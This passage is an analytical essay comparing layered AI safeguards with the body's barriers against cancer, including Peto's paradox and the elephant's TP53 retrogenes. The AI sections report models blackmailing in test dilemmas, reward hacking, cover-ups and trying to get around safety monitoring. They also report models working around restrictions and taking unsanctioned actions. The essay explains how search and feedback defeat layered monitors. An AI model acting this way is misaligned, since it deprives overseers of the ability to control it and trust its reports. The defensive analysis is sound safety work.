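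The quality of the advice mattered greatly. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave and why. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards its better attempts.

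Cutting the rate of misbehavior from 22% to 1% is a 22-fold improvement. Adding one independent layer that misses one in ten cases would give a 10-fold improvement, and adding two would give a 100-fold improvement. The 22% and 1% rates come from scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior, so they don't measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

### Whether the improvement carries over

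DNA repair can mend a break in any gene, including one that has never broken in that species. Training is useful as prevention only if it works similarly well in situations nobody anticipated.

Prevention doesn't always reach beyond the cases used in training. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky because it can hide a problem without removing it. Training on the advice conversations did better on the broader audit, which is the paper's best evidence that prevention can reach beyond the training cases.

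*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also found that background documents can change what a model learns from later examples. Two models first read documents about different sets of intended values, then learned different values from identical alignment training.

OpenAI had less success with a related method. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but that the effect tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the model had read about good AIs or bad ones. The companies used different models and documents, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that success with one model is weak evidence about the next. Kutasov and colleagues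 accept that other developers might not get the same benefits.

Later training can also create new faults. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that much current misbehaviour comes from rewarding models on tasks that are hard to grade, where a model can earn rewards by appearing to succeed. It also argues that training a model's character hasn't overcome this in practice. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that it would, and they say developers also need to make the rewards consistent with the behaviour they want.

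Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside AI models, gives a less optimistic account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey warns that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

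A cover-up resembles a mutation more than an ordinary mistake does, because it can disable a barrier. An agent that hides its actions makes its monitor less useful. Training that made cover-ups rarer would reduce harm directly and keep the monitor working, so the benefit could be larger than the simple multiplication for AI gives.

Developers may soon find remedies faster. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten types of failure, including deception and privacy violations, and found training methods that improved the test results for all ten without making the models less capable. However, Anthropic didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

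None of these researchers argues that better training makes other safeguards unnecessary. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the original dilemmas, but Kutasov and colleagues say their tests can't rule out catastrophic actions elsewhere. They recommend aggressive monitoring during training. Lindsey also wants better monitoring based on a model's internal activity, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

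## The case that AI failures are not random

Nunney's formula and the calculations for AI layers both treat failures as random draws. For AI, this assumption is right only if the source of the harmful actions does not take the layers into account. The objection to the comparison with cancer is that the source often does take them into account.

### Four sources of failure

Failures can depart from randomness in several ways, and some do more damage to the case for layers than others. At the plumbing firm, a bad payment could come from at least four sources:

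- A random fault. The agent misreads a smudged invoice and tries to pay £9,000 instead of £900. The mistake has nothing to do with the £1,000 limit, so the payment program blocks it.
- Selection among random faults. The firm tries 20 versions of the agent and keeps the one whose payments the classifier blocks least often. That may be the most careful version, or it may be the one whose mistakes the classifier can't recognise.
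- Optimisation during training. The developer rewards the agent each time the classifier passes one of its payments. The agent gets better at producing payments that the classifier passes, and some of those may be fraudulent.
- A search for a way through. A fraudster sends one fake invoice after another and changes each in the light of what happened to the last. The agent might even do the searching itself, if it treats a blocked payment as an obstacle to work around.

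If faults are random, a layer's miss rate stays at its measured value, although a common cause such as a power cut can still disable several layers at once. Selection, optimisation and search all raise the miss rate, because the failures that remain are increasingly ones the layer can't catch.

### Why cancer is more than chance

Mutations arise largely without regard to their effect. A cell is no more likely to lose TP53 because the loss would help it multiply. But the effect matters afterward, because a mutation that lets a cell multiply leaves more cells that carry it and can acquire the next one. Biologists call this multiplication clonal expansion.

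The growth of a cell with one hit into a clump can undo much of the protection that comes from multiplying small chances. In a tissue with 10 million stem cells, each with a one in 10,000 chance per decade of taking any particular hit, about 1,000 cells would have taken the first hit after ten years. If they remain single cells, the chance that any of them takes the second hit in the following decade is roughly one in ten. If each has grown into a clump of 1,000, about 100 cells will take it. If the clumps have 10,000 cells or more, the average clump would contain a cell with the second hit, and the second barrier would do little except cause a delay.

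Not every hit gives a cell this advantage. A cell that loses one of its two copies of a tumour suppressor gene often multiplies no faster, so selection doesn't favour it until it loses the second copy too.

Bodies also have defences against selection among their cells. Capp et al. (2023) divide the processes that restrain this evolution into those that reduce mutations and those that reduce the advantage a mutant cell gains. In cancer, both kinds have failed. The argument for layers relies on counting barriers, and the argument for prevention relies on measuring DNA repair. Neither measure includes the advantage a mutant cell gains.

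Some viruses rely on chance even less. Papillomaviruses copy their DNA with the cell's own machinery, which is fully active only when the cell is preparing to divide. One viral protein, E7, disables RB, which would otherwise keep the cell from dividing. Losing RB tends to make p53 halt or kill the cell, but a second viral protein, E6, causes the cell to destroy its p53. SV40, a monkey virus, disables both RB and p53 with a single protein, which Firsanov and colleagues used in their first experiments on whale cells.

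A cell would normally need four hits to lose both genes. In the bowel cancer model of Caulin and colleagues, each extra hit that a cancer requires cuts the risk about 41-fold. An infection equivalent to four hits would raise a cell's risk nearly three million times (41 to the fourth power). Papillomaviruses don't cause typical bowel cancer, so this figure only indicates the scale. They cause nearly all cervical cancers, yet most infections clear up by themselves, and a cancer typically takes 15 to 20 years to develop. The other barriers, including the immune system, usually prevent cancer even after two important ones are lost.

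### Are cancer cells cheats?

If cancer cells resemble opponents who exploit the body's rules, cancer might be a fair model even for AI systems that exploit their own rules. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as cheating within a cooperative group. A body depends on its cells to limit their division, die when they should, do specialised work, share resources and maintain their surroundings. Cancer cells break these rules and gain an advantage over their neighbours. The paper adds that cheating in this sense needn't be a strategy that the cells evolved to use.

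Some evolutionary biologists object that the description makes cancer sound too much like a contest. Gardner (2024), in *Multilevel Selection and Cancer*, argues that there is no real conflict between selection on cells and selection on whole animals, because a tumour dies with its owner. The argument rests on reproductive value, which is the contribution that a class of cells makes to distant future generations. If ε is the reproductive value of body cells, the total effect of natural selection is:

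(1 − ε) × selection among germline cells + ε × selection among body cells

Germline cells are eggs, sperm and the cells that produce them. Tumours outside the germline consist of body cells, for which ε is zero or very close to it. However quickly these cells multiply, they have almost no effect on the sum. Gardner leaves aside the exceptions, which are the few cancers that spread from one animal to another.

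The philosopher Samir Okasha takes this argument seriously. In *Cancer and the Levels of Selection* (2024), he concludes that the idea of a conflict between cells and organisms can still be saved, but only by assuming a link between cancer and the origin of multicellular life. One way to make the link is the biologist Leo Buss's theory of how multicellular life evolved. Another is atavism, the idea that cancer cells reactivate a set of genes inherited from single-celled or very simple ancestors. Daignan-Fornier and Pradeu (2024) have reviewed atavism critically, so a defence that uses it depends on a disputed theory.

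Okasha also compares tumours with species. Most species die out without leaving daughter species, but natural selection still acts on their members while the species exists. Gardner answers that selection does occur within a tumour but doesn't affect how the animal population evolves. Okasha finds this hard to reconcile with what Gardner wrote in 2015.

By the end of the exchange, the two seem closer than the word "cheat" suggests. Okasha distinguishes cases where two levels of selection contribute to one evolutionary change from cases where two separate changes affect each other, and puts cancer in the second group. Cells evolve inside a body over years, while species evolve defences over many generations.

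A tumour that evolves a way past p53 can almost never pass it on to a tumour in another animal, which has to start again. Papillomaviruses do pass from person to person, so selection has had time to shape proteins that disable two barriers together. People who attack AI systems are more like the virus, since they can reuse a successful method and share it. An elephant's barriers evolved mostly against tumours that each started from nothing, so their success is weak evidence of how well layered safeguards would work against attackers who can learn from one another.

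### Training that rewards whatever passes a check

AI training can produce selection without any attacker. In reinforcement learning, behaviour that earns a reward becomes more common, even if it earned the reward by fooling the grader. Researchers call such fooling reward hacking.

Training an agent on a safeguard's verdicts can make the safeguard much less effective. Suppose an agent would take 100 harmful actions a month, and a classifier always detects 90 of them and never detects the other ten. A developer trains the agent on the classifier's verdicts until the detectable actions are 100 times rarer. The agent now takes 10.9 harmful actions a month, about a ninth as many as before. But ten still go undetected, as many as before the training, so the classifier's miss rate has risen from 10% to 92%. A developer who assumed the miss rate was still 10% would expect only about one undetected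 action a month. The outcome could be worse, because the training might also make the undetectable actions more common.

This is why Shah and colleagues warn against training a model on the outputs of its own monitor. The benefits of prevention and layers multiply only if the developer improves the model some other way.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) finds that a disproportionate share of misaligned behaviour comes from defective training environments, the practice tasks and the software that grades them. The worst environments are those where a model can cheat, or can't succeed without cheating. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on its model Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was piling up caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. During an overhaul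 that spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks.

To test what would happen without such checks, the company then trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model was willing to take potentially harmful actions to complete its tasks, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

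The comparison includes the same model before and after training, so it is good evidence that the training caused the change. It is also evidence against the view that failures are random, since 80 separate grading defects produced a general tendency to get past safeguards. However, Anthropic deliberately concentrated the environments with these defects, so the experiment doesn't measure how strong the effect is in ordinary training. Anthropic also says that cheating isn't the only cause of misalignment.

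The body's second defence is to reduce a mutant's advantage, and the nearest equivalent for AI is to ensure that cheating brings no advantage. When Anthropic added a classifier to its riskier training environments to detect escape attempts, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it.

### How search changes the arithmetic

If three layers each let through one attempt in 100, someone who tries at random and learns nothing from failures will need about a million tries on average to get through all three (100 × 100 × 100). Someone who can see how far each attempt got, and can keep whatever worked on the earlier layers, will need only about 100 tries per layer, or 300 in total.

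The table gives the average number of tries for different amounts of feedback.

| What the searcher can see and keep | Three layers | Four layers | Three layers, each ten times stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing until an attempt succeeds | 1 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
| Progress at the first layer only | 10,100 | about 1 million | about 1 million |
| Progress at every layer | 300 | 400 | 3,000 |

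A fourth layer makes the search 100 times as long without feedback but adds only 100 tries with full feedback. Clonal expansion works much like feedback, because a large clump of cells preserves the first hit while giving the second many chances to occur. A tumour suppressor gene with two working copies is closer to a layer that gives no feedback, since losing one copy brings the cell little or no advantage.

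A defender's layers should therefore reveal little about what stopped an attempt. The plumbing firm's payment program could notify the agent only that it has refused a payment, and send the reason to the owner through a channel the agent can't read. The owner could still correct an honest mistake. If the agent has to correct its own mistakes, withholding the reason will slow it down, so the firm has to decide how much delay it can accept.

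Limiting the number of tries also helps. A search that needs 300 attempts will fail if the firm suspends the agent after three refusals. During high-risk evaluations, Anthropic now runs a classifier that blocks any escape attempt it flags, ends the task and alerts a person.

These figures apply only if each layer has some chance of passing a bad attempt. More attempts don't help against a rule that holds for every input, such as the payment program's block on paying any account that isn't on its list.

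### Models that work around restrictions

An AI agent doesn't have to be hostile to search for a way past a safeguard. It may treat the safeguard as one more difficulty to overcome in finishing its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server without permission, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data or got around the limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

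Most of this behaviour was what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given (quoted in Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

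Even mild persistence by an agent makes a harmful action more likely to get through. A layer that misses one harmful action in ten has a 41% chance of letting at least one through if the agent makes five independent attempts. With two such layers, five attempts raise the chance from 1% to about 5%. An agent that learned from each refusal would be even more likely to succeed. If the system ends the task at the first refusal, the chances return to 10% and 1%.

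A persistent agent is still different from an enemy. In its September assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that the models never abandoned their assigned exercises for another aim, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. However, when researchers altered one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Lindsey also later described AI systems trying to cover up forbidden actions, which suggests that models are not always so open about what they do.

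These incidents probably overstate how persistent models are in general. Anthropic notes that cybersecurity evaluations favour persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. The plumbing firm's agent would have less reason to probe its surroundings, though it might still look for another way to pay a supplier after a refusal.

### One flaw in every copy

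Every running copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a flaw in the weights is in every copy. Such a flaw is more like an inherited mutation than one that arises in a single cell. In Li-Fraumeni syndrome, for example, every cell starts with one of its two copies of the tumor-suppressor gene TP53 already defective.

This changes the role of C, the number of cells in Nunney's formula. C multiplies the risk because each cell takes its hits separately. If 1,000 agents each have a separate 1% chance of a dangerous flaw, at least one will almost certainly have it, and about ten will on average. If the 1,000 agents are instead copies of one agent that has a 1% chance of the flaw, there is a 99% chance that none has it and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average number of flawed agents is ten in both cases, but copying makes a failure much less likely and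 much larger if it happens.

The number of running copies therefore can't simply stand in for C. It still matters, because more copies encounter more situations, so a situation that triggers a hidden flaw will turn up sooner, and many copies may then fail in the same way. The number of different situations the copies encounter would be a better counterpart to C, although situations are much harder to count than cells.

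A shared flaw may cause failures only some of the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity challenge 43 times. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the runs, or 21%. Its weights were the same in every run, but a model's wording of each step is partly random, and a small difference early in a task can lead to a very different outcome. Similarly, in Li-Fraumeni syndrome every cell carries the defective gene, but very few ever start a tumour. This was a single test of one model with its usual cyber safeguards turned off, so it can only illustrate the pattern.

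The nine runs show why treating each failure as a separate accident would be a mistake. If 1,000 agents shared a tendency like this one, about 200 of them might misbehave in the same situation on the same day. A monitor built from the same model might have the same weakness, which would be a common-cause failure.

Flaws in shared weights are also easier to correct than inherited mutations. Testing one copy of a model provides evidence about all of them, and a developer who finds a flaw can replace every copy, whereas doctors can't yet replace a defective TP53 gene throughout a patient's body.

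### Many failures are ordinary errors

Defenders of the comparison can reply that many AI failures do not result from search or selection, and that the random model may still fit them. Some of these failures come from human error. The incidents Anthropic reported in July were possible because a third party had misconfigured a test environment and left internet access open. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning because of several misconfigurations, and that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

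Models make ordinary errors too. According to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July 2026. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police. Nothing in the account suggests that the model wrote the tip to get past a spam check. Even a layer that nobody designed for AI agents can work well against an error like this.

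The random model, however, holds only if the gaps in the layers are unrelated to the actions that meet them. After the July incidents, Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found that models had used various misconfigurations in their sandboxes, the isolated computing environments meant to contain them. No outside system was compromised. The misconfigurations were accidental, but a model that works around restrictions will find more of them than chance would predict. A persistent agent can search each layer until it finds a gap, unlike the hazard in Reason's Swiss cheese model, which travels in a straight line and usually hits solid cheese.

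Non-random failures are a reason to want more than one layer of safeguards. Anthropic says the July incidents showed that it had been relying largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. Non-random failures make calculations that treat layers as independent less reliable, but a system with only one layer is no better protected against them.

How much non-random failures weaken layered safeguards depends on how common those failures are. Suppose again that an agent attempts 10,000 harmful actions a year behind five layers, each of which misses one in ten. If all of those actions are random errors and the layers are independent, about one gets through every ten years. But if 1% of them, or 100 a year, come from training or search that has found the layers' shared blind spots, five layers may stop those 100 no better than one would, and about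 ten would get through every year. Treating all the actions as random errors would be correct for 99% of them but would understate the number that get through about a hundredfold.

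## Did large animals evolve more barriers against cancer?

The cases for barriers and for prevention both rest on the premise that large animals have much better protection against cancer than small ones. In February 2025, Butler, Baker and colleagues seemed to contradict this in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, which reported that larger species get more cancer. The increase they found is credible enough to take seriously, but too small to overturn the premise. It is less clear whether the protection consists of extra barriers, and the most famous example, the elephant's 20 copies of TP53, is weaker evidence than it seems.

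### Cancer rises with body size, but only slightly

The data came from *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), which Zachary Compton's group had published six weeks earlier. It drew on 16,049 necropsies (animal autopsies), mostly from zoos. Butler and colleagues had body sizes for 263 of the species: 90 mammals, 79 birds, 63 lizards and snakes, and 31 amphibians.

Most earlier studies had compared the percentage of animals with cancer in each species. Butler and colleagues thought this method tended to hide an effect of size, so they modelled the number of tumours directly with a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. For birds and mammals, their model amounts to:

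ln(expected malignant tumours) = a + b × ln(necropsies) + 0.126 × ln(body mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are estimated from the data. The model also accounts for the tendency of closely related species to be alike. The slope on body mass is 0.126, with a 95% interval of 0.029 to 0.221.

Expected tumours therefore scale with an animal's mass to the power 0.126. Doubling the mass increases them by about 9%. A 10,000-fold difference in mass, as between a 300 g squirrel and a 3,000 kg elephant, multiplies them by 3.2, with an interval of 1.3 to 7.7. If cancer rose in proportion to the number of cells, the exponent would be 1 and the elephant would have 10,000 times as many expected tumours as the squirrel.

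The estimated effect of lifespan is even further from what the multistage model predicts. In Nunney's formula, the slope on lifespan would equal the number of hits a cancer requires, so it should be at least two for most cancers. Among birds and mammals, Butler and colleagues estimated a slope of −0.212, with an interval of −0.777 to 0.337, so they found no clear effect of lifespan. They caution that this result needs more data. They had usable ages at death for only 61 species of birds and mammals, and a species' maximum lifespan is a poor guide to how long the animals in a zoo lived.

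### What the paradox was supposed to be

Butler and colleagues called the paradox false because they took it to mean that size and cancer are not associated. The University of Reading's *Bigger animals get more cancer defying decades old belief*, a press release about the paper, defined it the same way.

In *Paradoxical indeed*, Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) replied that a modest rise in cancer with size doesn't answer Peto's question, which was why people don't get many orders of magnitude more cancer than mice. They added that earlier studies had also found modest rises. They are right about what Peto asked, but a looser definition of the paradox, under which any rise with size contradicts it, was common. Compton's own group had used it in the abstract of *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates*, which describes the finding that cancer increases with adult mass as "contrary to Peto's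 paradox".

Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, quantified the objection. In Butler's data, the share of animals with cancer rises from about 2.5% to about 7% as body mass increases roughly 3,000-fold. If every cell carried the same risk and a small species had a rate of 2.5%, an animal with 3,000 times the mass would be expected to develop about 75 cancers, even if it lived no longer. Simons also compared the two groups' results on a common scale. Butler's analysis gives a rise of 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in mass. Compton's gives 0.65, or 2.9 after a correction for length of pregnancy. The two sides disagree much more about whether to call the pattern a paradox than about how cancer rates change with body mass.

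In his commentary on the dispute, Lynch accepts both that the paradox is false in the strict sense and that large species still get less cancer than their size would suggest. He notes that elephants and rock hyraxes both have a cancer prevalence of about 4.5%, whereas Nunney's formula gives a 1.6 million-fold difference for colorectal cancer if defences stay the same.

Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, reanalysed seven datasets with methods that account better for uncertainty. In Compton's data, malignant tumours were more common in larger mammals and amphibians, but not in larger birds or reptiles. In the data behind *Cancer risk across mammals*, however, larger species were slightly less likely to die of cancer. This could mean that large animals resist lethal cancers better, but tumours may also have to grow bigger to kill them, and zoos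 may look after them more carefully.

The data are limited. A typical species had around 40 necropsies, and with fewer than 25 it is difficult to tell a true cancer rate of 10% from zero. When Dujon and colleagues shuffled the numbers of necropsies among the species 50 times, the rise in mammals remained statistically significant in 42. The heaviest mammal in any of the seven datasets weighs 4,800 kg, so none includes a great whale, where the paradox should be greatest. Dujon and colleagues consider the paradox unresolved, though they think better data will very likely show that large species get less cancer than their number of cells predicts.

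No one in the dispute has found that cancer rises anywhere near in proportion to body size. Butler and colleagues themselves write that birds and mammals grew larger without the cancer burden their size would suggest. So large animals have something that limits cancer and that small animals either lack or have less of.

### Did changes in size bring better defences?

Butler and colleagues also looked for signs that defences had evolved along with body size. For each species, they calculated an index of how much and how fast body size had changed over its evolutionary history. Among birds and mammals of the same size today, species with a higher index had fewer malignant tumours. The Asian elephant's history of size change was associated with a 56% lower predicted rate of malignant tumours, and a small fruit bat's with a 12% lower rate.

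In November 2025, Butler, Baker and colleagues published a follow-up, *Divergent evolutionary dynamics of benign and malignant tumors*, which analysed the two kinds of tumour separately. Both were more common in species with greater body mass, but only malignant tumours were rarer in lineages whose size had changed quickly. This is roughly what we would expect if evolution had added late barriers that stop a harmless growth from becoming dangerous. Better DNA repair should have made benign tumours rarer too, although perhaps by too little to detect.

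The estimated effect of body mass increases once the model takes this history into account, but it remains tiny beside a proportional rise:

| Analysis of birds and mammals | Slope on body mass | Increase in malignant tumours for 10,000 times the mass (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass alone, February 2025 | 0.126 | 3.2-fold (1.3 to 7.7) |
| With history of size change, February 2025 | 0.158 | 4.3-fold (1.8 to 10.6) |
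| With history of size change and of new species forming, November 2025 | 0.172 | 4.9-fold (1.7 to 12) |
| Proportional rise | 1 | 10,000-fold |

Compton, Boddy and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent understandings in comparative oncology*, call the statistical model "deeply flawed" because, they say, it adds or subtracts a fixed number of tumours for a given body size, regardless of how many animals were examined. This criticism seems mistaken, since a Poisson regression normally adds logarithms, as in the equation above, so body size multiplies the expected count. But Compton and colleagues also reanalysed the data with their own method and found no link between past changes in size and malignant tumours in either birds or mammals. Because the original result disappears under a different reasonable method, it is too uncertain to build on.

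Their other objection is harder to answer. The index measures how fast size changed but not whether the animals grew or shrank, so it gives the same score to a lineage that grew quickly and one that shrank just as quickly. The lineage that shrank might keep strong defences inherited from large ancestors, whereas the one that grew might not yet have evolved the defences it needed.

Even if the effect is real, it accounts for only a small part of the protection. A 56% reduction is a factor of about 2.3, while over a 10,000-fold range of body mass, the observed rise in cancer is about 3,000 times smaller than a proportional rise would be. Most of the protection must come from something large animals share regardless of how quickly their ancestors changed size. Identifying it will take work by geneticists and cell biologists, because comparing tumour counts can't reveal what it is.

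### The elephant's extra copies of TP53

In 2015, Lisa Abegglen and colleagues reported that the elephant genome has at least 20 copies of TP53, while the human genome has one (which a cell inherits from each parent). They also estimated that cancer kills about 4.8% of elephants, compared with 11% to 25% of people, according to *Chromosome‐level Asian elephant genome assembly and comparative genomics of long‐lived mammals*. The extra copies seemed a simple explanation for Peto's paradox, since TP53 is perhaps the most important tumour suppressor gene and elephants are the largest land animals.

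Sulak, Fong and colleagues (2016) traced the origin of these copies in *TP53 copy number expansion*. Of the African elephant's 20 copies, one is the ordinary gene and 19 are retrogenes, extra copies made from a gene's RNA, usually without the control regions that switch the original on. The first retrogene arose about 64 million years ago in a common ancestor of elephants, manatees and hyraxes, and manatees and hyraxes still have only that one. In the elephant lineage, stretches of DNA containing the retrogene began to duplicate about 40 million years ago. The team estimated that the extinct mastodon had three to eight retrogenes, mammoths about 14, and the Asian elephant 12 to 17. The number of retrogenes rose over time much as the animals' body size did.

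The cells behaved as the theory predicted. Abegglen's team damaged the DNA of white blood cells with radiation and of fibroblasts with doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug. In both cases, more elephant cells than human cells self-destructed. Cells from people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, who have only one working copy of TP53, were the least likely to do so. Sulak and colleagues found that elephant cells needed the retrogenes for their stronger response, and that adding an elephant retrogene to mouse cells made them more sensitive to DNA damage.

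An elephant cell's 20 TP53 genes may not be 20 separate barriers, although *What Animal Cancers teach us about Human Biology* reasons along those lines when it says that p53 is harder to disable in elephants because more copies have to mutate. If all 20 genes worked independently, a cell would need 40 hits to lose p53 instead of two. That would be far more protection than an elephant needs, since Nunney's formula calls for only one or two extra suppressor genes.

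Elephants' medical records are less impressive than the theory. Compton and colleagues cite two surveys of Asian elephants. Both found tumours in about 41% of the animals, but one found malignant tumours in 0.4% and the other in 14.6%. African elephants may do better. Preston, Rogers and colleagues (2023) report in *Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria* that a survey of 35 African elephants found no malignant tumours. But even if the true rate were 8%, a survey of 35 animals would find no cases about one time in 20. Abegglen, commenting on Butler's paper, said it confirmed her team's finding that elephants get less cancer than their size predicts. Butler and colleagues agree, but found nothing exceptional about the Asian elephant.

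### Broken before they multiplied

In the 2022 paper that supplied the formula for the elephant's cancer risk, Nunney mainly tried to find out whether natural selection had spread the retrogenes. He found no evidence that it had.

The full elephant p53 protein is 390 amino acids long. By comparing deletions in the DNA of elephants, manatees and hyraxes, Nunney showed that the ancestral retrogene was broken before it began to duplicate. A deletion had shifted its reading frame, so only about the first 157 amino acids still corresponded to p53. The sequence after that was scrambled, and the protein ended early. All 19 copies descend from this broken retrogene. Later mutations damaged most of them further, and in 14 of the 19 the part that corresponds to p53 is now at most 88 amino acids long. None of the 19 has the parts that p53 needs to bind to its target genes in the normal way. The retrogene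 with the longest surviving stretch of p53 has lost the signal that starts protein production.

A broken gene can still be useful, so Nunney also looked for signs of selection in the part that survives. If a gene's protein is useful, selection removes most mutations that change it. If selection favours a new version, they accumulate. With no selection either way, the ratio of mutations that change the protein to those that don't, adjusted for how often each could arise, is about 1. In the first 88 positions of the retrogenes it was 1.20, which is not significantly different from 1. A more sensitive test found two positions where selection seemed to have favoured changes. But it also found one in the scrambled part, which can't have done anything useful for as long as elephants have existed, so both results are probably false positives.

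The remaining evidence is the match between the number of copies and body size, but chance could also produce it. Each retrogene and its duplicates can duplicate again, so the number grows exponentially even if the copies are useless. A rate of about one duplication per copy per million generations would be enough to produce the observed pattern. Elephants were getting larger over the same period, so the number of copies and body size would have risen together anyway. The African forest elephant provides a partial test, because its ancestors became smaller after they separated from those of the savanna elephant. Its lineage continued to gain retrogenes as it shrank, and it now has more than 20.

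Nunney allows that one or a few of the retrogenes may have turned out to be helpful after they had spread, and that selection may then have kept them. This could explain why elephant cells are so sensitive to DNA damage. But he notes that this sensitivity would work mainly by removing damaged cells before they acquired more mutations. In his formula, that counts as a lower mutation rate, not an extra barrier. So even if some retrogenes do help, the elephant's best-known defence may be at least partly evidence for prevention.

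### What a retrogene does in a cell

Biologists have proposed several ways a fragment of p53 might help. Another protein, MDM2, normally helps keep p53 scarce by marking it for destruction. According to *Beyond the Lab*, fragments from the retrogenes might attach to p53 and shield it from MDM2, or attach to MDM2 so that it can't bind to p53. Either way, the cell would have more p53. As Nunney objected, neither mechanism would help a cell that had lost its ordinary TP53 gene.

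Preston and colleagues, whose team includes Abegglen, have since found a third possibility. They tested the retrogene that elephant tissues use most, which they call number 9 and Sulak and colleagues call number 12. Its protein has 180 amino acids, of which a little over half match p53. Elephant cells are hard to work with, partly because no one has a line of them that grows indefinitely, so the team put the gene into human cancer cells. The cells began to kill themselves, even when the team had removed the cells' own TP53 gene. The protein travels to the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, and triggers cell death there without switching on any of the usual p53 target genes that the team measured.

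This partly answers Nunney's objection, because it shows that a retrogene's protein can act without p53. But the team forced human cells to make the protein, and elephant cells may never make enough of it to matter. The fragment was also no better at killing cells than human p53 cut off at the same point, and was weaker than the full protein. If selection had shaped the retrogene over millions of years to suppress cancer, one might expect its protein to kill cells better than shortened human p53.

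A better test would be to remove the ordinary TP53 gene from elephant cells, damage their DNA and see whether the retrogenes still made the cells die. If they did, elephants would have at least one extra barrier of the kind the theory requires. It's plausible that the retrogenes help p53, but until someone does this experiment, it remains unproven that they can substitute for it. Reviews don't yet reflect these doubts. *Mechanistic Insights into Wildlife Cancer and Conservation Strategies*, from August 2026, still presents the extra copies of TP53 as one of the best-characterised defences against cancer in wild animals.

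### A second gene with the same weakness

Elephants also have seven to eleven extra copies of a gene called LIF. One of them, LIF6, was once nonfunctional but later acquired a working switch. When a cell's DNA is damaged, p53 turns on LIF6, whose protein goes to the mitochondria and kills the cell.

LIF6 adds a new mechanism on a different gene, but it is not an independent barrier because p53 switches it on. A cell that loses TP53 also loses the protection of LIF6, even if LIF6 itself has not mutated. The equivalent at the plumbing firm would be a second payment program that checks the same list of approved suppliers as the first. It might catch some errors that the first program missed, but both would approve a payment to a fraudster whose account was on the list.

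Elephants have other defences besides their 20 copies of the gene TP53. *Enhanced sensitivity, robust p21 activation, and sustained DNA repair responses* compared elephant and human cells after damage that locks the two strands of DNA together. The elephant cells were more sensitive to it, but they also produced a strong signal to stop dividing and continued to repair their DNA. *Pervasive duplication of tumor suppressors in Afrotherians* found that extra copies of tumour suppressor genes are common throughout the group of mammals to which elephants belong, which includes many small animals. An unusually large share of the genes that duplicated in the elephant's own lineage are involved in DNA repair. *Rapid evolution of genes with anti-cancer functions* lists 496 elephant genes that selection appears to have altered. Many of these probably have nothing to do with cancer, but that still leaves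 plenty of candidates.

### Other animals, other defences

The best evidence that barriers increase with size comes from rodents, which range from mice to animals of more than 50 kg. Nunney cites a comparison of fibroblasts from 15 rodent species in which the larger species more strongly suppressed telomerase, the enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. Telomerase suppression is a recognised barrier to cancer, and according to Dujon and colleagues it appears in rodents over 10 kg. This supports the first view, but only for one barrier in one group of mammals.

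Small, long-lived animals have evolved different defences against cancer. Naked mole-rats are mouse-sized, and they fell furthest below their predicted rate of malignant tumours of all the birds and mammals in Butler's analysis. Their cells stop dividing unusually early when they touch one another, and they produce hyaluronic acid, which is protective. Blind mole-rats, which aren't close relatives, rely on necrosis, a violent form of cell death. *Pervasive loss of regulated necrotic cell death genes* reports that elephants, manatees and hyraxes have instead lost many of the genes for controlled necrosis, so lineages evidently lose mechanisms as well as gain them.

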